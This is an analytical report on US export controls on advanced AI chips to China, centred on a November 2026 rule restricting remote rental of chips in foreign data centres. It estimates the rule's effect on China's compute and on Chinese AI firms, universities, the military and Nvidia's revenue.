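Analysts could have foreseen the customs block. In December 2025, Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* and Reuters reported that Chinese officials might limit H200 imports or make companies buy Chinese chips alongside them. The Institute for Progress noted that Chinese regulators had recently banned two weaker Nvidia chips, apparently to promote domestic ones, but expected them to treat the H200 differently because China had nothing to match it. IAPS reasoned that Nvidia could easily meet the cap if BIS approved the licences, but didn't consider whether Beijing would allow the imports. CNAS described the customs block in its January paper but still used the cap to estimate the rule's effect.

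The cap is a fair guide to the worst case, which matters to people deciding whether to allow the sales. Beijing can start admitting chips faster than Washington can recall those that have already left the United States. If Beijing admitted the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, China's compute would move forward by about two months. But readers could easily mistake a headline that China "could acquire" 900,000 chips for a forecast.

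An analyst can forecast sales by taking the smallest of three numbers: the chips the seller can supply, the chips Washington licenses and the chips Beijing admits. Beijing's decision is uncertain, so the analyst has to assign probabilities to it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst in January 2026 gave Beijing a 50 per cent chance of admitting 50,000 chips, a 30 per cent chance of admitting 200,000 and a 20 per cent chance of admitting all 890,000. The expected number is about 263,000, less than a third of the cap. Under the delay formula, that is worth about one month of compute, compared with more than three for the full cap.

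Beijing also chose which uses to allow. It wanted the H200s for training, where Huawei's chips are weakest, so each one it admits probably helps Chinese developers more than an average chip would. The amounts are still small, with the large Chinese companies getting about 10,000 each. IAPS calculated that 280,000 H200s would put DeepSeek level with xAI's Colossus 2 data centre as of March. A cluster of 10,000, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, would take almost ten months to complete a training run of 10^26 operations.

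A good forecast also has to include what Chinese buyers do when they can't get the chips they want. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market, three times its price a year earlier. CNA also relays a report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that needs no special permission. If each card provides 0.3 H100e, the most the general export limit allows, the order totals about 900,000 H100e, equal to the whole H200 cap. But the cards are a poor substitute for H200s in training large models, and Chinese companies might have bought many of them anyway.

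Grunewald's total for China could still prove roughly right, even though most of the H200s never arrived, because he may have underestimated Huawei's supply. He expected Huawei's domestic production to supply about 80,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, while Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei works out to 250,000 to 380,000.

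## A worked case: the November 2026 rule on rented chips

The rule on rented chips tightens the export controls, which permission to sell the H200 had loosened. Beijing's response decided how much that loosening mattered, but the effect of the new rule depends more on American officials and on the owners of data centres in Malaysia. No Chinese model reflects the rule yet, so any estimate of its effect is a forecast.

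### What the rule requires

Until November, Chinese companies openly rented advanced chips abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, described such deals as legal even when the data centres were in the United States, and noted that Chinese customers had reserved capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years at a time.

Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a foreign data centre will rent Chinese companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. Separate data centres that work as a single pool count together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings. The limit is low. WilmerHale points out that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

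The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. A data centre operator needs BIS's permission to start renting its existing chips to Chinese companies above the limit, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already do so have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to BIS guidance reported in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). BIS will decide case by case and has not said what factors it will weigh.

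The licence requirement also applies when a non-Chinese customer uses the chips to train or supply models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers have to ask data centres who their customers are. If a data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

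Chips sent to Malaysia and four other countries need a separate licence, whoever will use them. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. American buyers in the first five countries are exempt, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the exemption requires monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore receive chips in Malaysia without this licence, but it still needs the other one to rent more than the limit to Chinese customers.

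Chips that run only "commercial recommender systems" are exempt from the rental licence. These systems rank or suggest products, videos and posts based on a user's past behaviour. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. Operators must report their use of the exemption to BIS, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

### How ChinaTalk gets from chips to months

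ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect as a compute delay. It counts only "frontier-usable compute", which it defines as chips in clusters of more than 2,000, whether those clusters are in China or rented abroad.

By that count, rented chips make up a third of Chinese compute instead of a fifth. The rented total is 1.2 million H100e, about what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. If that is a third, China has about 3.6 million frontier-usable H100e out of some 6 million in total. That would mean nearly every rented chip is in a large cluster, compared with only half of the chips inside China.

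The estimate is sensitive to the assumption that half the chips inside China are in large clusters, which outsiders can hardly check. Rented chips would make up 27 per cent of frontier-usable compute if two-thirds were in large clusters, and 43 per cent if only a third were.

IFP estimates that China rents 24 per cent of all its compute, according to Mint, so the comparable ChinaTalk figure is a fifth, not a third. IFP's share comes to 1.1 million H100e, almost the same amount as ChinaTalk counts, so the two groups disagree mainly about how much other compute China has. *Jensen Huang is back* in The Straits Times reports that Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates a rented share of roughly 30 per cent.

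The rule won't stop all of this compute. The share it stops depends on how much rented compute it legally covers, how many licences BIS approves and how much compute leaks to Chinese firms anyway. In ChinaTalk's model, every ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule actually stops adds a bit more than a month of delay by the end of 2028. Uncertainty about this share accounts for about half the spread in the model's results.

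In its headline, ChinaTalk says the rule buys six months of lead. If the lead grows linearly, by 1.1 months for every ten percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops, six months corresponds to stopping about 55 per cent and letting about 45 per cent through.

It also describes compute, not models. At the growth rates used for the H200 case, a six-month compute delay holds back China's best models by only about 2.2 months.

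Its model leaves out the part of the rule that stops chip factories and packaging companies from clearing advanced chips for Chinese designers by self-certification. TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause some shipments to ByteDance and Baidu. If BIS refuses licences for those chips, the whole rule will deprive China of more compute than the rental estimate.

### The simple formula on the same rule

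The comparison from the delay formula uses the 1.9-fold yearly growth in IFP's forecast for China, but rented chips supply much of that growth. On the figures in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, China's other computing capacity would grow from 3.6 million to 6 million H100e, only 1.7-fold. That slower rate fits a full cut-off better, because Chinese companies would have to catch up without rented chips.

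The table assumes that the rule stops every rented chip and that nothing replaces them.

| Share of compute removed | Whose share | Delay at 1.9-fold growth (months) | Delay at 1.7-fold growth (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | ChinaTalk, all compute | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| 24% | IFP, all compute | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| 30% | Hutong Research, all compute | 6.6 | 8.4 |
| 33% | ChinaTalk, frontier-usable compute | 7.5 | 9.5 |

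ChinaTalk's rate of 1.1 months for every ten points would give 11 months if the rule stopped all chip rental, compared with 7.5 to 9.5 in the last row. At least part of the difference arises because the formula uses the rented share of late 2026, while ChinaTalk's figure is for the end of 2028. In IFP's forecast, rented chips rise from 22 to 32 per cent of all Chinese compute in one year, so a rule that stops them removes a larger share later. At the slower growth rate, the formula gives 11 months if the rented share of frontier-usable compute reaches 37 per cent, only slightly more than today.

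That growth may not have happened even without the rule. SemiAnalysis had predicted that overseas leasing by China's big cloud companies would only double by 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. Newer chips do more work with the same power, so compute would have grown faster than power use, but probably not at IFP's pace. Slower growth in renting would shorten the delay.

ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to documents that a House committee released on the day the rule took effect. BIS returned the applications without action. Approval would have added about as much compute as China's whole rented pool. The baseline for the November rule should exclude these chips, because under older rules BIS already presumed it would refuse licences for Chinese companies' foreign sites. The applications still suggest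 that Chinese companies wanted far more compute abroad than they had, and some of that demand would probably have turned to renting.

### How much the rule will actually stop

The simplest way to calculate the rule's effective reach is to multiply the share of compute it covers by the share that BIS doesn't license and the share that doesn't leak. All the inputs below are invented, and every ten points of effective reach counts as 1.1 months of lead.

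| Case | Legally covered | Licences approved | Leakage | Effective reach | Delay by end of 2028 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 10% | 15% | 73% | 8.0 |
| Middling | 90% | 25% | 25% | 51% | 5.6 |
| Loose | 60% | 50% | 35% | 20% | 2.1 |

In the middling case none of the losses looks serious, yet together they let half the compute through.

Enforcement is the largest unknown. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, but BIS has to enforce it, and critics accuse its parent, the Commerce Department, of stalling earlier action on smuggled chips. A week after BIS issued the rule, President Trump helped restore Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive, which made ChinaTalk doubt how strictly the department would enforce it. Chris Miller is more optimistic. He told Mint that even "half-hearted enforcement" would make the rule a fairly big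 shift.

The government had eight export-control officers stationed abroad last year, one of them in Southeast Asia. It plans to have 20 by the end of 2026 and could have 65 a year later if Congress pays for them. Inspections can also fail. According to an indictment, in December 2025 a company showed a visiting officer dummy servers carrying stickers it had peeled off the real ones.

BIS may not need many inspectors, however, because the rented compute it knows about is in only a few places. Three data centres in Johor hold about 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites with likely Chinese tenants. The presumption against silent customers also makes suppliers cautious. Within days of the rule, at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries in Southeast Asia, and bankers had paused a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre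 that would serve ByteDance. Suppliers and lenders were reacting to uncertainty, though, and could return quickly if BIS grants licences freely.

The rule could also lose in court. It reverses BIS's older guidance on computing services, and Congress hasn't passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill BIS supported that would have given the agency power over remote access. WilmerHale therefore thinks it's unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

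The rule's recommender exemption requires exclusive use, but BIS will decide how to interpret and check that. McGuire warned that a broad reading could make the exemption "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". DayOne, which runs the two largest of the Johor sites, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one customer with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk takes this customer to be ByteDance. Short-video apps depend on recommender systems, but ByteDance also trains leading AI models, and an inspector would struggle to tell from outside which chips were doing which job.

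Even honest use of the exemption could weaken the rule. If ByteDance moved recommendation work from China to Johor, it could use the chips freed in China for training. No regulator in Johor would see a violation. ByteDance would gain less where users need fast responses from nearby servers, and nothing where the work already runs abroad.

DayOne's main tenant appears in both problems. If BIS treats that tenant as a recommender business, the rule could leave out much of the compute it was written to cover, even if BIS enforces the rest well.

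**Renting inside the United States.** The rule covers foreign data centres, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia. The chips China rents make up only 13 per cent of the 9 million H100e that King counted as available to rent worldwide. ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify the point. Informal pressure may close the route sooner. Oracle cancelled its reported lease to Tencent after officials expressed concern, before BIS issued the rule.

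Small rentals are a weaker workaround. Replacing 1.2 million H100e with rentals just below the limit would take nearly 1,600 unlinked data centres, none with a cluster big enough for frontier training, though they could still help with serving models. Middlemen might instead find large clusters in countries that American officials watch less closely. A consultant at Hutong Research told Hindustan Times that these might include Japan or Kazakhstan. The limit applies there too, so the middlemen would have to hide who the customer is.

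American companies may take over some of the chips the rule frees. Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company whose major Chinese customer is ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70 per cent of its clients by mid-2027. By itself, a transfer of 1.2 million H100e would add only about 3 per cent to American compute, or about four days to the American lead under the lead formula. The rule works mainly by taking compute away from China.

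Industry officials told Mint that some smaller operators with only Chinese customers may find it more profitable to disappear and smuggle their chips into China. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Bloomberg report of excess capacity in the region, which gives owners a reason to sell. If a quarter of the rented chips reached large clusters in China, the delay in the last row of the first table would fall from 9.5 months to 6.8.

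Beijing could offset more of the loss than smugglers could. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong equal half the rented pool. If Beijing admitted them because of the rule and companies installed them in large clusters, the same delay would fall to 4.3 months. They count as a response to the rule only if Beijing would otherwise have kept them out.

### What to look for by mid-2027

ChinaTalk's forecast runs to the end of 2028, so events in the first half of 2027 can't confirm its estimate of the lead in months, but they can show whether an effective reach of about half is realistic.

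| What to check | Supports a reach of half or more | Suggests a much lower reach |
|---|---|---|
| Licences after 17 February | BIS refuses or sits on most applications from sites serving Chinese AI developers | BIS approves most of them |
| Recommender exemption | Operators claim it for a small part of Johor's capacity | DayOne's sites qualify almost entirely |
| Johor data centres | Chinese tenants leave, and other customers or idle chips replace them | The same tenants stay and use as much power as before |
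| Smuggled H200 servers in China | Prices stay near or above October's 6 million yuan | Prices fall sharply while Beijing still blocks legal imports |
| Data centres in the United States | Few new leases to Chinese companies | Large leases that replace those in Malaysia |

Some of this evidence may stay private. BIS doesn't have to publish its licence decisions or the reports on recommender systems, although the House committee's release in November shows that Congress can obtain such data. Malaysia may also provide some evidence, since its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. High power use alone wouldn't show that a rule had failed, because an American tenant would use power too.

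Release dates are easier to observe. Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months and launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, so Kimi K4 would be due around January. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that a person familiar with the company told Reuters K4 could slip to about the middle of 2027. The source also said the gap between releases could grow to a year or more if Moonshot lost all its overseas compute. Moonshot prefers overseas providers for training and has been looking for capacity in Europe. If K4 arrives on the old schedule and is a large improvement, the rule has probably not cut Moonshot off from overseas compute, though Moonshot may have trained the model before February.

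A late K4 would support the forecast less strongly, because training runs often go wrong for other reasons. It also wouldn't prove that the whole country was delayed by six months, since the source expected that delay at one unusually exposed company. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is a worse test. It was already late when the rule took effect, partly because American companies had made their models harder to distil.

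Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If a leading laboratory trains a flagship model on Huawei chips by mid-2027, Chinese companies may be replacing rented compute faster than the calculations here assume. How much they can replace would still depend on how many chips Huawei can make.

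The capability gap will be weak evidence of the rule's effect by then, because a six-month compute delay would eventually add only about two months to the gap, which has varied by far more than that in the past.

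## Which Chinese firms and users are blocked and which are slowed

A six-month delay for China as a whole is an average across companies in very different positions. Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion) on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026. Moonshot rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign data centres. A firm that sells a tutoring app may need eight chips. The same rule can cripple one of these companies, delay another and hardly affect the tutoring firm.

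### A test for one firm and one task

A firm is blocked if it can't get the compute a task needs at any price within the period studied, and slowed if it can get it later or at higher cost. Deciding between the two takes three numbers:

1. the smallest cluster that finishes the task in a useful time
2. the largest cluster the firm can assemble in the period, counting chips it owns, buys, rents or smuggles
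3. the extra cost or wait compared with a world without the controls.

A firm is blocked if the largest cluster it can get by the end of 2027, at any price, is smaller than the smallest one it needs. It is slowed if it can get a large enough cluster by then but has to pay more or wait longer.

**A large pretraining run.** Pretraining builds a model's basic abilities and needs one big cluster. A run of 10^26 operations that has to finish in 90 days needs at least about 32,000 H100e, because an H100 working at 40 per cent of its peak does about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in that time. The table shows what several ways of doing that run would involve.

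| Route | What it takes | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| One foreign rental just under the BIS limit | 760 H100e | 10 years |
| The H200s Beijing has let a large company import | 10,000 chips | Nearly 10 months |
| Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 systems | 140 systems, about $1.1 billion | 3 months |
| H200 servers from the unofficial market | 4,000 servers, about $3.6 billion | 3 months |

The Huawei row uses the $8 million price that a Hutong Research analyst gave The Straits Times, and assumes that each of the 384 chips in a system does 60 per cent of an H100's work, as DeepSeek's engineers found. The analyst said the price put the system out of reach of smaller developers, but it works out to about $35,000 per H100e, which isn't extravagant. Getting 140 systems would be harder than paying for them, since they would use an eighth of all the 910C chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this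 year. The row also assumes that a three-month run on Huawei chips succeeds, although DeepSeek's R2 run failed.

The smuggled servers would have cost about $1.2 billion a year earlier. Blackwell chips are also expensive. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put the black-market price of a B300 rack at $2.8 million. As long as such markets exist, export controls rarely block a rich company completely.

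A company might adapt an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters to its own field by training it on a billion tokens of specialist text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or 1.9 × 10^20 in all. Eight H100s would finish in 17 hours. Eight of Huawei's Ascend 950s would need about two days if they fall as far short of their specifications as the 910C does. At one byte per parameter, the finished model takes up 32 gigabytes of memory and fits on a single modern AI chip. The company could rent ninety times as much compute in Malaysia without reaching the BIS limit, so the chip controls neither block nor slow this work.

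### When each kind of work suffers

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that American defences against distillation would hurt some Chinese laboratories sooner than the rule on rented chips would. Distillation is used mostly in post-training, when developers refine a base model for particular tasks, while the rule mainly affects the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

Losing access to a big cluster affects a laboratory only when it next needs to pretrain, which may be six months or a year after its last flagship model. Operators that were already renting to Chinese companies also have until February 2027 to get a licence, so some runs under way in November could finish on the old terms. In the meantime, a laboratory can keep improving its existing base model. In November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, while its much larger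 GLM-5.5 was late. Zhipu claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

Serving users is the work least exposed to a rule on foreign data centres, because it depends on chips already installed, many of them Chinese. Service can still get worse immediately if a laboratory moves chips from serving to training. Since mid-November, DeepSeek has limited the length of documents its chatbot will read, and people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Hindustan Times, that the company was prioritising training. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions after releasing Kimi K3 in July, and apologised in October for limiting use of K3.1 Pro. Both of Moonshot's restrictions came before the rule, so they point to an earlier shortage. DeepSeek's limit began at about the time BIS announced the rule, too early for the company to have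 lost much rented compute because of it.

### Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance

According to Hindustan Times, the three largest companies probably hold large stockpiles of Nvidia chips and are first in line for the best Chinese ones. Even so, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer to train. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* quotes him as saying that everyone now had less advanced compute "no matter when you actually started leasing or building capacities outside of China".

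A stockpile doesn't prevent this kind of delay because the compute used in leading training runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year. A company that trained this year's model in three months would need 12 to 15 months to train next year's on the same chips, unless it found better methods. Tencent wants its next model to be much bigger than the current Hy4, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* (2026).

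Tencent expects little harm to its cloud business, which mostly runs finished models. Ganglani (2026), in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*, quotes its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, as saying that running them now takes a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Executives have reason to reassure investors on an earnings call, so Lau's admission about training is better evidence than Mitchell's optimism about the cloud, although Lau also had reason to blame a late model on a new American rule. In 2025, however, Tencent said that a lack of chips was holding back cloud growth because it was keeping them for its own use, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*.

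Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, suggested to investors that growth in cloud revenue could slow from 53 per cent in the latest quarter to between 30 and 45 per cent, before recovering to 50 per cent or more by 2028. One year at the slower rates would leave revenue 5 to 15 per cent lower than a year at 53 per cent. Wu said it was too early to know the effect on the Qwen models. He also said that chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip division, could already train very large models, but he expected T-Head to raise production only in 2027 or 2028. Until then Alibaba is exposed to the controls. Paul Triolo, the consultant who spoke to VOA, said Alibaba and Moonshot rely more heavily than others on Nvidia chips abroad.

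ByteDance is harder to judge because it doesn't hold public earnings calls. It plans to spend more on chips of its own design and to keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. The November rule also threatens that plan because it tightened Chinese chip designers' access to TSMC and Samsung. ByteDance could lose rented chips in Johor and some of the chips it designs in the same year.

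All three are slowed. They can afford the expensive routes in the first table, but spending more can't raise Chinese factories' output. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and is considering moving up to half of that to Chinese suppliers. Half is about $2.2 billion, enough for 280 of Huawei's systems, which would contain about 107,000 910C chips, a quarter of this year's expected output.

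### DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax

The smaller laboratories are trying to do the same with fewer ways to get the chips. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Will DePue linked Blackwell chips to three start-ups, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and to Ant Group, the financial company affiliated with Alibaba.

Moonshot is in the weakest position of those whose plans are known. Reuters' source in The Business Times warned that losing all overseas compute could stretch the company's release cycle to a year or more, and said that computing capacity inside China couldn't make up the shortfall. Moonshot has also reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The 10^26-operation run needs about 69 million H100-hours, which would cost $280 million at the late-2025 rent of $4 an hour, so the scrapped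 deal was worth roughly half of one such run. Renting had become harder even before the rule. Downing reported in early November that Nvidia's overseas cloud partners faced a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota.

Whether Moonshot is blocked or slowed depends on the period. If Kimi K4 slips from January 2027 to the middle of that year, Moonshot is blocked from releasing a flagship model in the first half of 2027 but only slowed over the full year. A claim that the controls "block" a company should therefore give the dates it covers.

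Reuters' sources point to two causes for the delay of Zhipu's GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters that the company had planned to release in November. Stronger American defences against distillation contributed to the first delay, after which Zhipu hoped to finish by the end of the year. One source said the rule on rented chips could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. If so, the rule would add up to three months, or more if the launch slips past March. This account rests on a few anonymous people describing plans that may have been optimistic anyway.

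DeepSeek has gone furthest in replacing Nvidia. It is training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. If each chip delivers about 0.4 H100e, its planned data centre of 160,000 Ascend 950DTs will supply 64,000 H100e, twice the smallest cluster for the example run. But Benjamin Ho of Maybank, a Malaysian bank, told The Straits Times that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. That wait slows DeepSeek, and it could still be blocked from training at the frontier if long runs on Ascends keep failing.

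Less is known about MiniMax. Ho considers it and Moonshot the most vulnerable, because both would have to rent compute from Chinese rivals. Those rivals are short of chips for their own models, and Tencent's choice in 2025 suggests they would meet their own needs first.

A delay of the same length can do more damage to these companies than to Tencent, because they aren't profitable and raise money by releasing new models. Ivan Su of Morningstar, a financial-services firm, told Hindustan Times that "stalling out is an existential risk" for companies without other income. If a chip shortage leaves a laboratory twelve months from its next model with cash for only nine, it will need more money before the release. Investors may fund the extra months, but engineers may still leave for companies that have chips.

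### Lack of chips or lack of money

Chinese start-ups would have less compute than their American rivals even without the controls. Chan (2026) told Congress that American export controls and a shortage of capital both limit these start-ups' compute. Epoch AI's comparison of Anthropic's spending on compute in 2025 with that of MiniMax and Zhipu shows how large the effect of the capital shortage could be.

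Anthropic spent about 20 times as much as the average of the two, which gives a lead of about 13 months under the lead formula. If the controls also double what a Chinese company pays for each unit of compute, the compute ratio is 40 to 1 and the lead is about 16 months. Ending the controls would then remove three months, and the other 13 would come from the difference in spending.

That split probably overstates the role of money, because the controls also affect how much companies spend. A company can't spend money on chips that nobody will sell it, and investors are less willing to back a laboratory that might not get them. We can only tell a shortage of chips from a shortage of money by looking at individual firms. A firm is short of chips if it has cash but is waiting in a queue, and short of money if it couldn't afford the smallest useful cluster even at the uncontrolled price.

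By this standard Tencent lacks chips. It spent 166 billion yuan on capital investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than twice what it spent in all of 2025. After the rule, a source told Reuters that its spending would fall in 2027. A company that rich would be unlikely to plan to spend less during an AI race if it could buy the chips it wanted, though some of the fall may follow from a year of stockpiling. Alibaba, which once planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, spent $7.5 billion in the last quarter alone.

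There is mixed evidence on whether chips or money limits the start-ups more. Moonshot turned away paying subscribers, which suggests it lacked chips, although its subscribers' fees may also have been too low to cover the cost of more. DeepSeek is waiting for chips it has already planned to buy. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that shortages of computing capacity had repeatedly slowed research over the past year. But the 10^26-operation run would cost about $280 million in rent even without controls, and a laboratory must also pay for experiments, which usually cost more than the final run. Chips are the tighter limit for DeepSeek and perhaps for Moonshot. For MiniMax and Zhipu, money is at least as likely to be the tighter limit, based on Epoch AI's figures.

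### Companies and people who use AI

Most Chinese companies that use AI never train a large model. Jia Zijian, who founded the education company Inspired AI, told AFP in The Straits Times that the export controls had minimal effect on firms building applications, because very few train their own models and those that do "don't need very high-end computing power". He speaks for one company, but small applications do need little computing power. Chinese developers also publish the parameters of many of their best models, so a company can download one and run it on whatever chips it has.

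Developers have also made those models cheaper to run. Chan describes designs that use only some of a model's parameters for each token, and notes that Moonshot stores a model in 4-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 8-bit ones. These savings are one reason Tencent's claim that it can serve customers on few Chinese chips is plausible.

Users are still affected indirectly when model-makers run short of chips. People who upload long documents to DeepSeek's chatbot get worse service than in October, and companies that build on a flagship model will wait for its successor. Firms that pay for a hosted model depend on how their supplier divides its chips, but they can usually switch suppliers, so they face inconvenience and some delay.

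### Universities and the military

BIS wrote the first controls partly to keep advanced chips from China's armed forces, so defence-linked buyers are the users it most wants to block. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit trade, gives some evidence of how these buyers and Chinese universities fare. C4ADS examined procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for about $1.7 million, or $30,000 each. The chips were often hidden in large orders among many other products, and regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled the sales.

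The military connection is weaker than the count suggests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute under the industry ministry, bought four A100s for a communications platform. Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely, but had not yet awarded the contract. The university has supplied a design institute owned by a state shipbuilder that makes warships. C4ADS worries about these links, but the stated purposes are civilian. The contracts show that institutions with defence ties can get controlled chips, but not that the armed forces use them, and secret military purchases wouldn't appear in public documents anyway.

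Contracts also don't show how many universities gave up looking for restricted chips. If a department wanted eight H100s but settled for Huawei chips, its contract wouldn't show that it had wanted H100s. The controls seem at worst to slow universities that buy chips in small lots. Few universities could have paid for a frontier training run even without the controls.

Enforcement would have to be almost perfect to deny buyers a few dozen chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025. If the United States had stopped 99 per cent of that, the remaining 6,600 would still have been more than a hundred times what C4ADS found.

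Small buyers also have more routes to getting chips. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, studies the similar problem of withholding AI models and argues that a restriction delays only those who lack another way to get what they want. The paper's model assumes that routes are independent, so the chances of success through each add up. A buyer with three routes that would each take a year on average expects to wait four months. Closing one raises the wait to six months, and closing two raises it to a year. Only closing all three blocks the buyer. A laboratory that needs 32,000 H100e has few routes, whereas a university that needs four chips can try any reseller in the country. The model somewhat overstates evaders' chances, because a single crackdown can close several routes together.

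Small buyers can also rent chips. The Carnegie Endowment counted at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that had sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. Renting a few dozen chips falls far below the November limit, though American suppliers still may not knowingly serve the Chinese military.

If the armed forces wanted a large cluster, Beijing could take one from its companies. The 32,000 H100e for the example run is 0.7 per cent of the compute IFP thinks China can use, so the controls can't reliably block a military project of that size either. They can keep Chinese models in general behind American ones, limit how widely the armed forces could use AI if they had to share scarce chips with everyone else, and force a Chinese company to give up its next model to free chips for such a project. Those are reasons to want the controls, but they all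 depend on slowing China's whole AI industry, so supporters have a weaker case when they describe the rules as narrowly aimed at the military.

### Huawei and the other gainers

Huawei gains the most. It took a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, about twice its share two years before, according to the Chinese broker Everbright Securities. Chan cites similar figures from the research company IDC, which put Chinese chipmakers' share of the market at 41 per cent in 2025 and Huawei's at about half of that. The bank UBS expects Chinese chipmakers to supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028. One of Reuters' sources said Huawei will again be Tencent's largest Chinese supplier in 2027.

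Rising market share exaggerates Huawei's gain, because the controls shrink the market. Suppose Chinese companies buy 100 units of compute, 40 of them Chinese. If foreign supply falls from 60 units to fewer than five and Chinese supply stays the same, the Chinese share rises to about 90 per cent. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, is already running at 98 per cent of capacity, according to Ho. In the near term Huawei therefore gains mostly from higher prices, customers who sign up years ahead, and engineers at DeepSeek and elsewhere who find the faults in its software. If V5 performs well, Huawei will also have its first proof that its chips can train a leading model.

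Smaller chipmakers also expect orders. Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Chan. Tencent may spend more with Enflame, a chipmaker it backs. Analysts cited in *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance’s AI billions?* (Liu, 2026) thought Iluvatar CoreX was the second-tier firm best placed to win business from ByteDance. Alibaba plans to list T-Head in Hong Kong. The big cloud companies also gain because start-ups that lose access to the chips they rent abroad may have to rent from them.

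Not every Chinese chip designer benefits. Reuters reported in November that TSMC had suspended some advanced orders from Chinese companies and was generally steering them towards much older manufacturing processes. Those designers now have to compete for capacity at SMIC. American controls already cut Huawei off from TSMC during the first Trump administration, so it has had years to build up its supply at home.

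## What the controls cost firms and countries outside China

Nvidia once had about 90 per cent of China's AI chip market. It has lost most of that business, including customers who now buy from Huawei, but it is still growing faster than almost any company its size. Other firms outside China have less to fall back on, including Malaysian data centres built for Chinese tenants and the banks that lent to them.

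### The sales Nvidia lost and the sales that replaced them

When export controls stop a sale, the chipmaker loses the difference between what the Chinese buyer would have paid and what the next buyer pays. If chips are scarce, another buyer is already waiting, so the difference is small. If chips are plentiful, the chipmaker may lose the whole sale.

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion, of which licensed sales to China made up $2.4 billion, or just over 2 per cent. The company forecasts about $130 billion for the next quarter, and Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that this assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China. Nvidia therefore expects total sales to grow by about $14 billion even without the $2.4 billion from China.

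Nvidia's forecasts for China are cautious, so it may earn revenue there even when it forecasts none. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, reported in August that the company still expected no data-centre revenue there, but the $2.4 billion came in the same quarter. This time Nvidia has also stopped shipping, so the forecast is more likely to hold.

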